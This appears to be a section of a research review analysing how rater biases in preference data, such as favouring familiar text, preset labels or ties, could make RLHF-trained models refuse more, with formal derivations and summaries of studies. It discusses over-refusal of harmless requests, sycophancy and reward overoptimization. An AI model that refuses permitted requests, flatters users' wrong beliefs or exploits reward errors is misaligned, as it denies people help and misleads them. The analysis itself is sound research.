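A base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training on ratings, offers a way to measure familiarity. It gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on everything before it, so conventional phrasing scores high and odd phrasing scores low. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used these probabilities to test for typicality bias, which is raters' preference for more probable or familiar text at equal quality. They assumed that the reward behind raters' choices has this form:

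r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r_true is how useful the answer really is. The base model gives the answer a probability of π_ref(y | x), and ε(x) is noise. If α is positive, raters reward more probable answers even when they are no more useful.

To estimate α, the researchers needed answers of equal usefulness. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate scores for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness, and took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness score. They checked whether the more probable answer in each pair tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They measured probability as the average log probability per token, because total probability falls as an answer gets longer.

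The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more probable than its rival therefore had a 59–60% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score. With all 28,283 pairs included and an adjustment for differences in correctness, the estimate fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that HelpSteer's raters favored text to which a base model assigns high probability. It is weaker evidence that they favored it for being familiar, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A correct answer can still ramble or miss the point, and a base model may assign such text a low probability. Answers with equal scores can also differ in quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters compare answers directly as well as score them, and found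 a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The test could also understate the bias, because if familiar wording makes an answer seem more correct, matching on correctness removes part of the effect.

Part of α could also be a preference for length, because raters tend to like longer answers and later words are usually easier to predict than early ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ran into this effect of length while studying AI judges of short stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. When they scored a one-word story, "Silence", without its prompt, it came out as highly unpredictable, because the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict. They put the prompt back and also controlled for length. Zhang and colleagues' formula includes the prompt, but their regression has no term for length.

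Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the one to which a base model assigned the higher probability. Across five smaller base models, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. The lowest rate is within sampling error of 50%. The answers in each pair weren't matched for correctness, so the preferred answers may be more probable because good answers tend to be more probable than bad ones. Only two of the datasets consist purely of human judgements. GPT-4 judged the answers in a third, and the fourth mixes sources.

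Raters don't always prefer the more probable text. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences with a wide range of probabilities. Ratings generally rose with probability but fell again for the most probable sentences. A single weight α can't represent both the rise and the fall. If raters of modern models behave the same way, they prefer ordinary prose to odd prose but don't want the most predictable sentences.

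The test also differs from the formula because it used the average log probability per token instead of the total for the whole answer. If both answers have 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias narrows a trained model's outputs, but the formula predicts far less narrowing with the smaller weight.

They suggest several psychological causes. One is mere exposure, in which people come to like things they have met often. Another is processing fluency, or how easy something is to take in, which people tend to treat as a sign of truth and quality. If exposure matters, raters should grow fonder of stock chatbot phrases as they read more of them. If fluency matters, raters should favor a clear sentence even the first time they see it. The HelpSteer data can't be used to separate the two effects, because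 nobody varied what raters had read before or how easy the answers were to read. A preference for easy text may not be a mistake, since the person who asked the question also has to read the answer.

Neither cause involves a status quo, and familiar answers often recommend change. If somebody says their old glasses give them headaches, the most predictable advice is to have an eye test and buy new ones. So the HelpSteer estimates don't show that raters would teach a model to recommend leaving things as they are. Researchers could test for status quo bias by telling raters that one answer is what the model currently gives, and varying which answer gets that description.

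### Labels that are already filled in

Preset labels are closer to the inheritance question that Samuelson and Zeckhauser used, because the rater can keep a label that is already there. In many labeling projects, a model proposes a label and a person checks it, which costs less than having people label from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment on this kind of work with 2,784 people in *Bias in the Loop*. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure for one year "according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which ones were wrong.

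How often people kept a wrong figure depended heavily on the type of error. They kept about 18% of figures with typing errors, such as confused digits, and about 23% of figures from the wrong year or category. They kept 69% of figures that didn't fit a definition in the instructions.

We can't attribute all of these mistakes to the preset figure. Every participant saw one, so we don't know how many would have made the same errors with a blank form. In one table, the preset figure was correct but seemed wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. If participants had strongly tended to keep the preset figure, most would have gotten that table right.

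Making labels more work to reject led people to keep more of them. Half of the participants had to enter the right number whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. This group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, and the advantage disappeared in a regression with more controls.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect didn't either, which is surprising if people base their trust on a system's record. Participants' general attitudes toward AI mattered more. Among those who had taken a survey about AI a week earlier, people with favorable views missed more errors. Skeptics were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. These findings are correlational, and more than half of the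 participants had not taken the survey.

Beck and colleagues' participants had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, so the figures were not strictly defaults, though "correct" became the easier choice when rejecting a figure meant finding a replacement. Anchoring, a shift in judgement toward a value someone has already seen, doesn't depend on what happens if they do nothing. People who trust a model treat its label as evidence, which can be sensible. If the model is right nine times in ten and the rater is unsure, accepting its label is usually the best guess.

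To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary whether the same label is preselected or shown as plain text, and whether it is credited to a machine or a person, then compare the results with those from a blank form. Beck and colleagues always showed the label as text and credited it to the AI.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task anchored on a language model's suggestions, and leaves open whether experts would resist better. The evidence conflicts on whether people become less critical with practice. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators questioned a model's labels at first and grew more comfortable with them over time, but only two people worked with the labels. The students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) stayed about as critical as they began,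 with the share of suggestions accepted going from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in another. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoided anchoring by showing annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own judgements.

Raters can also leave a wrong label in place because they think they chose it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain the choice. On four of each person's 20 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the same participant praised the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

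Trust in AI doesn't explain this, since participants believed the choice was their own. Nine people who had reported none of their four swaps described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed but been reluctant to speak up. Others may have had little preference between the answers. The result suggests that raters would seldom challenge a preset choice between two similar answers, but 91% is not an error rate for real labels, because ordinary rating software doesn't swap answers.

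### The order of the answers

Most rating screens have no preset choice, but one answer has to come first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists primacy and recency, the tendencies to favor what comes first or last, among the biases that could affect raters. The effects measured in human raters have mostly been small.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters favored the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Order should matter most when little else separates the options, and "slightly better" verdicts accounted for almost three-quarters of the gap. This fits an older experiment that Wu describes, in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one.

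But the second answers may have been better. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of them. Raters also gave the second answer the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9% for the first. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because raters presumably read the answers in the same order when they scored them.

Raters' lean toward one position seems to vanish when researchers randomize the order of the answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while three AI judges all leaned toward it, one of them choosing it more than 60% of the time. An even split could still occur if some raters favored the first answer and others the second. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, researchers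 checked more directly by repeating a tenth of the comparisons with the answers swapped, and people's verdicts were more than 90% consistent on average. When the order is random, any remaining position effect adds noise to the ratings but doesn't favor refusals or familiar answers.

### Ties and skipped comparisons

Declaring a tie, like skipping a comparison, is a form of inaction by the rater. Raters often declare ties when they can, as they did in about 31% of the Arena comparisons that Pasch analyzed.

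A tie doesn't show whether the rater thought both answers were good, thought both were useless, or couldn't tell them apart. In *PARIKSHA*, people picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where they judged both answers to contain hallucinations, so many of their ties in the other 47% presumably meant "both bad". The AI judge picked a winner in 87% of the same comparisons.

Some raters may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When surveys added an "I don't know" option, the pattern of answers changed dramatically. A rater who has to choose between two routine greetings is in a similar position, and the choice will look like a real preference in the data.

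Disagreement between raters can look like a tie once a developer averages their votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judge each pair of answers and may declare a tie. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about the better answer in about 39% of all pairs. In a sample of these disagreements, 38% involved how much detail an answer should give. Another 20% involved two different refusals, and 5% involved a refusal and an answer that complied. Raters evidently disagree about how a model should refuse as well as whether it should, though these shares also depend on which pairs were in the dataset.

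Wang and colleagues gave their raters no tie button because they wanted to discourage them from staying neutral and make them look closely at small differences. Raters could skip a task or say that neither answer was valid. The consistent preferences between equally scored answers suggest that forcing a choice did recover some information. But the average preference rounded to zero in 22% of pairs, and the researchers dropped those pairs from training. This removed even splits and also some weak majorities, such as when two raters slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second.

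They also removed the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. Together these steps raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that gain comes from dropping the tasks raters disagreed on most, which raises the score automatically.

A reward model also needs to learn when two answers are equally good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on the majority labels in MultiPref and measured the probability it gave to the answer it scored higher. This probability averaged 66% on pairs that most raters called a tie, when 50% would have been right, and 79% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority lowered the average to 58% for ties, but also to 67% for clear winners.

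Omission bias should matter most in close cases, which are also the most likely to end in ties. Suppose 100 raters compare a refusal with a slightly risky answer about painkillers. Thirty prefer the answer, 20 prefer the refusal, and 50 call it a tie. If the developer discards the ties, the answer wins 60% of the remaining votes, a gap of 0.41 in Bradley–Terry scores. Counting each tie as half a win for each side reduces the answer's share to 55% and the gap to 0.20. Without a tie button, 35 of the 50 undecided raters might have chosen the refusal because a wrong dose seemed worse to them than an unanswered question. The refusal would then have won 55 to 45.

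Close pairs can have a large effect on a reward model. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. The models still learned most of what they could from the ratings when the reversed pairs had the widest gaps in score, but learned almost nothing useful when the reversed pairs were the closest ones. Raters who have to choose wouldn't get every close pair backwards, so forcing a choice should do less damage. But if they mostly lean toward the refusal, hiring more raters won't cancel out the error.

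## How a small preference for refusals can grow during training

Suppose raters slightly prefer refusals when a refusal and an answer are equally good. A model trained on their choices may end up refusing barely more often than before, or refusing most of the time, depending largely on the strength of the KL penalty.

### From a 60–40 preference to a new refusal rate

Let b be a constant that raters add to the value of any refusal, whatever it says. Economists call this an alternative-specific constant. If v is the true value of a response, the chance that a rater picks the refusal is

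P(refusal chosen) = σ(v(refusal) + b − v(answer))

When the true values are equal, they cancel and leave σ(b). If raters choose the refusal in 60% of such pairs, b = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score refusals 0.405 too high. Comparisons alone aren't enough to determine b, as in the earlier example of the missed dose of medicine.

The objective in the last step of training, average reward minus β times the KL term, has an exact solution:

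π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. Dividing the probability of refusing by the probability of answering removes Z(x). If every response to a prompt has the same true value, what remains is

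new odds of refusing = old odds × exp(b/β)

Since exp(b) is 1.5, the multiplier is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. A model that starts out refusing 5% of the time has refusal odds of 1 to 19. With β = 1, the odds become 1.5 to 19, a refusal rate of 7.3%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, and the model refuses 75% of the time. At the same β, a 52–48 preference roughly doubles the refusal rate from the initial 5%.

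| β | Refusal rate if raters choose 60% refusals | Refusal rate if raters choose 52% refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 28.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 75.2% | 10.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 20.7% |

Researchers do use values of β this low. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran experiments at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They also showed that a trained model reproduces its raters' split only if β = 1 and the starting model gives both responses equal probability. With no penalty, a 51–49 preference leads the model to always give the preferred response, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) likewise argues that training on reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring text.

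Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the model match the reward model's preference split. This protects minority preferences, but it wouldn't remove a bias. If the only options were one refusal and one equally good answer, and the reward model favored the refusal 60% to 40%, the model would refuse 60% of the time even if it had started at 5%. With the standard penalty at β = 1, it would refuse 7.3% of the time.

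### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the refusal and the answer are equally good, that training reaches the optimum, and that nobody rescales the reward.

If the answer is better than the refusal by a gap g, the multiplier becomes exp((b − g)/β). With b = 0.405, β = 0.1 and g = 1, as in the missed-dose example, refusals fall from 5% to about 0.01%, so the bias makes almost no difference. If g is only 0.2, refusals rise to 29%, whereas with unbiased raters they would fall to 0.7%. As β shrinks, the model comes closer to always refusing when g is smaller than b, so even a modest bias could decide nearly all the close cases.

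By the same formula, a preference against refusals makes them rarer. In Pasch's Arena votes, ethical refusals scored about 1.9 points lower than the other answer on average. A gap of that size would cut a 5% refusal rate to under 1% at β = 1.

Real training usually stops short of the optimum. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, so a short training run should resemble one with a larger β. A model also can't set its probabilities separately for every prompt, because the same parameters produce all its answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid. It predicts that when β is small and the model can't reach the ideal solution, training will tend to settle on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs. A stock refusal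 that scores fairly well on every prompt might be such an output, though the analysis isn't about refusals.

The multiplier depends only on the ratio b/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The rationality parameter κ also matters because it changes the scale of the learned rewards. Developers usually treat κ as a fixed constant, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. If a developer sets κ to 0.5, the reward gap that fits the same 60–40 split is 0.81, and the multiplier at β = 0.1 rises from 58 to about 3,300. Knowing β is therefore little help in predicting how much a bias will grow unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

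### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

If raters choose at random between equally good responses, a small sample may happen to favor refusals, but a larger one will come closer to 50–50. If raters share a small preference for refusals, a larger sample will instead come closer to 60–40 in favor of refusals. The estimate of b would then have a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 comparisons and about 0.02 with 10,000, so the larger sample would give the developer a precise estimate of 0.405 when the right value is zero.

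Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to a different possible bias. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer emotionally validating answers. They have no direct evidence that this happens to preference raters, but their arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share. If conditions shift a fifth of the ratings by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves three points, for example from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in scores. If the bias were toward refusals, that would raise a 5% refusal rate to about 15% at β = 0.1.

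Raters with the same lean produce the same average shift whether or not they influence one another. Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to measure, because each new rating adds less information. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

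### How familiar answers gain ground

The same algebra applies to typicality bias, which Zhang and colleagues represent by adding α log π_ref(y | x) to the true reward. Dividing this term by β and taking the exponential gives π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the optimal policy becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Suppose the starting model assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two equally useful answers. Squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling these to add up to one gives about 69% and 31%. The more probable answer becomes even more probable, although it is no more useful. With a large enough exponent, the model would give only the most probable of its equally useful answers.

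The effect is probably much weaker for long answers, because the estimate of 0.57 for α applies to the per-token average. With 200-token answers and β = 0.1, the exponent is only about 1.03, and the 60–40 split barely changes. For a two-token answer, such as the name of a US state, the exponent would be about 3.9 and the split would become 83–17, if the estimate held for answers that short.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, and that more preference data won't remove it. The paper also found that fine-tuning on example answers can make a model's outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Training therefore doesn't always reduce variety, and when it does, raters may not be the cause.

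A preference for familiar text could also increase refusals, even if raters had no opinion about refusing. Refusals are often stock phrases, while answers vary. Suppose a model gives one particular refusal 5% of the time and each of 95 different answers 1% of the time, all equally useful. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% raises the refusal rate to 21%. If the model had split its refusals equally among five wordings, the rate would have stayed at 5%.

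### The analysis of sycophancy

The closest formal analysis of this kind of growth concerns sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's belief even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive how much any yes-or-no property of an answer changes in frequency when a policy reaches the optimum. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse of this one), the change for a given prompt is

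p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Suppose the starting model's responses have some property with probability p. The average of exp(r/β) is m₁ among responses with the property and m₀ among the rest. Training makes the property more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The proof doesn't depend on what the property is, so it holds for refusals too. If r differs between refusals and answers only by the constant b, the result is the same 7.3% and 75% as before. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has nothing to amplify on a prompt that the starting model never refuses.

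The theorem also covers answers of varying quality, and here the simple calculation can be badly wrong. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of change depends on how hard the developer optimizes. To apply it to refusals, suppose every refusal scores 1, 99% of answers score 0, and the remaining 1% score 3. Refusals have the higher average, and at β = 1 they rise from 5% to about 11%. Under stronger optimization, at β = 0.1, the few excellent answers dominate and refusals almost disappear. This pattern may be realistic, because refusals resemble one another more than answers do. If the reward model can recognize the excellent answers, the example gives good reason to doubt that stronger optimization always means more refusals.

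Shapira and colleagues also link the reward to the raters' choices. Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction can show whether raters favor agreement, just as only pairs with one refusal and one answer bear on b. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers get a higher average score exactly when the log odds of choosing them, averaged over those pairs, are positive. A type of response can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose 90% of refusals win 70% of their comparisons, and the rest, perhaps refusals to help in an emergency, win one in 10,000. Refusals would win 63% of comparisons overall but get a lower average score than answers. When the choices don't fit the formula, the result is guaranteed only if the bias is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

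The experiments used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's earlier reply. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored 128 generated responses to each question, 64 that went along with the user and 64 that gave a correction. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%.

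The researchers next had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on the others. The model also became more sycophantic after training with reinforcement learning.

These results support the link between reward and behavior better than the link between raters and reward, because the researchers measured the scores of finished reward models but did not measure bias in the people who supplied the comparisons. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, so differences in tone or length may partly explain the scores.

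The formula also applies to refusals, although the measurements do not. Best-of-N would be an easy way to run the same test on them, and it should be especially sensitive to a bias in close cases because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If all responses were equally good and b were positive, best-of-N would pick a refusal whenever the N responses included one, however small b was. If the model initially refused 5% of the time, best-of-N with N = 16 would raise that to 56%.

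Having raters write their own prompts may increase sycophancy but reduce refusals. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse in this setup, because raters who share a misconception will reward the answer that repeats it. Arena voters, who also write their own prompts, penalize refusals.

The paper also derives the smallest penalty that keeps a behavior from becoming more common. With a constant bias toward refusals, that penalty is b. In the worked example, subtracting b would keep the refusal rate at its starting value of 5%, which could itself be too high or too low.

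### Reward overoptimization

Overoptimization happens when a policy exploits a reward model's errors in predicting its raters. It differs from bias learned from the raters, which can be present even when the reward model predicts them perfectly. Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the gold model's scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Training the smaller models on more comparisons made the problem less severe, although with fewer than about 2,000 they learned very little.

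The gold model defined what counted as good, so the experiment could not detect a bias in the raters. If the gold model had overvalued refusals, a policy that refused too much would have received a high gold score. A developer who checks a trained model with the same kind of raters who supplied the comparisons has the same problem.

Errors in the reward model could make refusals more or less common. If it gives very high scores to a few bad answers, strong optimization will favor those answers over refusals. Refusals will become more common than b predicts if the reward model scores polite refusals as if they were careful advice.

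A limit on the total KL divergence only partly protects against a rise in refusals. Moving from 5% to 75% refusals on a prompt takes a divergence of about 1.7, whereas picking the best of 1,000 answers, as Gao and colleagues did, corresponds to about 6. They note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behavior with little KL divergence, and a shift toward refusing could be such a change.

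*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. It finds that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The formula closely fit the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It implies that K should grow roughly with log M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would justify about twice the divergence.

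That advice is sensible when the labels are right on average. If the labels share a bias toward refusals, collecting more of them does not reduce the bias, and a developer who follows the advice would also weaken the penalty that was limiting its effect. More data could then make the model refuse more often.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization gives the same result for the worked example in fewer steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the raters' choices from only the policy and the starting model. To predict that raters choose the refusal in 60% of pairs where both responses are equally good, the policy's odds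 of refusing must be exp(b/β) times the starting model's, as before.

With this method, the developer has no separate reward model to inspect for the bias b, which appears only as a change in the policy's probabilities, mixed in with everything else the policy learned. The method doesn't avoid overoptimization either. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance under direct methods also rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting model.

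### Refusals can grow without biased raters

Training on correct refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests. For *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on toxic prompts from HH-RLHF paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. The probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, even though no rater had compared a refusal with an answer. The researchers attribute the increase to similarity between prompts in the model's internal workings, which means that training on one prompt can also change how the model responds to another.

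*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar effect. Under the paper's assumptions, a training step on harmful prompts also makes the model favor refusing harmless prompts that resemble them.

A model may refuse more after training even if its raters were unbiased. To estimate how much rater bias contributed, researchers could find pairs in which the refusal and the answer are about equally good, rebalance the raters' choices on those pairs to 50–50, and train the model again. If refusals dropped sharply, the raters' preference for refusing probably caused much of the increase. If they barely changed, spillover from correct refusals would be a more likely explanation.

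## How reward models and AI judges score refusals

When the KL penalty is weak, a small offset in a reward model's scores can make a policy refuse much more often. Whether this happens in practice depends on how reward models and AI judges score refusals. Both usually score them below full answers. But AI judges penalize ethical refusals less than Arena users do, and some reward models rank a flat refusal above a partial answer.

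### Full answers, partial answers and refusals

For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States and had each ask a chatbot eight questions, which produced 3,840 rated responses. Each question came with an assigned motive. For example, someone asking how vaccines work might be a medical student with an assignment or a person writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful.

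GPT-4o had written the chatbot's replies in advance, using five strategies. Full compliance answers the question. Partial compliance gives general information without specifics and never mentions that anything is missing. A direct refusal just declines, an explained refusal adds a reason, and a redirection declines but offers something related. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, with these averages:

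| Strategy | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 5.34 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.25 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 3.60 |

Zheng and colleagues' regression results imply that replacing a full answer with a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points for participants with benign motives and 3.0 for those with malicious ones. They report the opposite, that participants with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals. Their regression has separate terms for the motive, the strategy, and whether the chatbot had treated the motive correctly. In this experiment the motive and the strategy completely determine whether the treatment was correct, so many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well and only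 certain sums of the coefficients are meaningful. The estimates above come from those sums.

Even participants playing users with malicious motives rated full answers as more ethically appropriate than direct refusals, by about 1.7 points. This doesn't show that people approve of dangerous help, because the questions were ordinary and the researchers had screened the replies for harmful content. A sound explanation of how vaccines work, for example, is little use to someone who wants to lie about them. The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their roles. The satisfaction of the person asking is a poor test of whether a chatbot should comply, because the harm may fall on somebody else, as when a swindler asks for a scam message.

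The researchers also scored the five strategies with five public reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge, using 45 harmless-sounding questions like those in the experiment and 440 requests that look harmful on the surface. On the harmless-sounding questions, most reward models shifted from full and partial compliance toward direct and explained refusals when the motive was malicious. Across both sets, partial compliance often ranked last among the four strategies that fall short of a full answer, and several models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. But the models didn't share a general preference for refusing, since two ranked full compliance first on the harmful-looking requests whatever the motive.

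These rankings are easy to overinterpret. A strategy can come last by a tiny margin, and the size of the margin determines how far training moves a policy. Refusing someone who has announced a plan to commit identity theft is also reasonable, so a high score for refusal there doesn't indicate omission bias. The low scores for partial compliance may have little to do with refusal, because GPT-4o was instructed to make those replies deliberately vague while appearing cooperative. It is reasonable for a reward model to score an evasive answer low, and participants may have liked the same answer because they didn't notice what was missing. A partial answer that openly says what it leaves out could score better with both reward models and participants.

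Some newer training methods reward partial help directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe general answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The helpfulness score also gives credit for a well-explained refusal that suggests alternatives. A refusal gets no reward for safety alone, so systems trained this way may not rank partial compliance as older reward models do.

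### AI judges are more lenient than users

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the Arena comparisons from the earlier study to two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each judge received the prompt and both answers, and either picked the better answer or declared a tie. The table shows the percentages of comparisons won, lost and tied.

| Type of answer | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
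|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama judged. The rates were higher with the AI judges partly because they declared far fewer ties, which raised win rates for every type of answer. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won about 14% with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. In Bradley–Terry scores, ethical refusals trailed the other answer by an average of about 1.9 with users, 0.5 with GPT-4o and 0.8 with Llama. Technical refusals trailed by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.0, respectively.

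Pasch also ran regressions that controlled for length, similarity to the prompt, and the type of the competing answer. Compared with normal answers, ethical refusals had a win rate 32 percentage points lower with users, 12 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with Llama. For technical refusals, the win rate was 20 points lower with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Both types of refusal therefore did worse than normal answers with users and both AI judges, though the AI judges penalized ethical refusals less than users did.

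A smaller penalty for refusals could noticeably change how often the trained model refuses. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on the users' votes and another on GPT-4o's, and the average gaps hold on every prompt. The GPT-4o reward model would score ethical refusals about 1.4 points higher. At β = 1, the policy trained with it would have about four times the odds of refusing as the policy trained on the users' votes. It would still refuse less often than the starting model, because GPT-4o's votes also penalize refusals.

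Pasch suggests that safety training taught the judges to treat ethical refusals as good conduct, but didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that the AI judges, unlike Arena users, had no use for the answer, in which case human bystanders might be just as lenient. However, technical refusals also withhold the answer, and GPT-4o penalized them about as heavily as users did. The bystander explanation is therefore probably incomplete, although the two types of refusal also come from different prompts. Having people rate responses to other users' Arena prompts would help separate the effect of being an AI from the effect of being a bystander.

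### Judges on divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Diverging Preferences*. They selected MultiPref pairs that had prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, divided the annotators, and contained one refusal and one complying answer. An AI judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%, and called the rest ties.

They also checked WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to score answers to real users' prompts. They ranked its prompts by the disagreement a reward model predicted and read the top 50. On 21 of these, at least one model had refused and another had complied. The judge preferred the complying answer every time. The researchers object that such a benchmark penalizes a developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some people think a model should.

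The two studies are compatible. In both, AI judges favored compliance over refusal. Pasch found that the judges did so less than users, a comparison that requires human votes on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues started from pairs on which people disagreed, but that includes pairs where the vote was three to one either way. If most of the splits favored compliance, a judge that chose it 68% of the time could be matching the annotators, or even leaning toward refusals compared with them.

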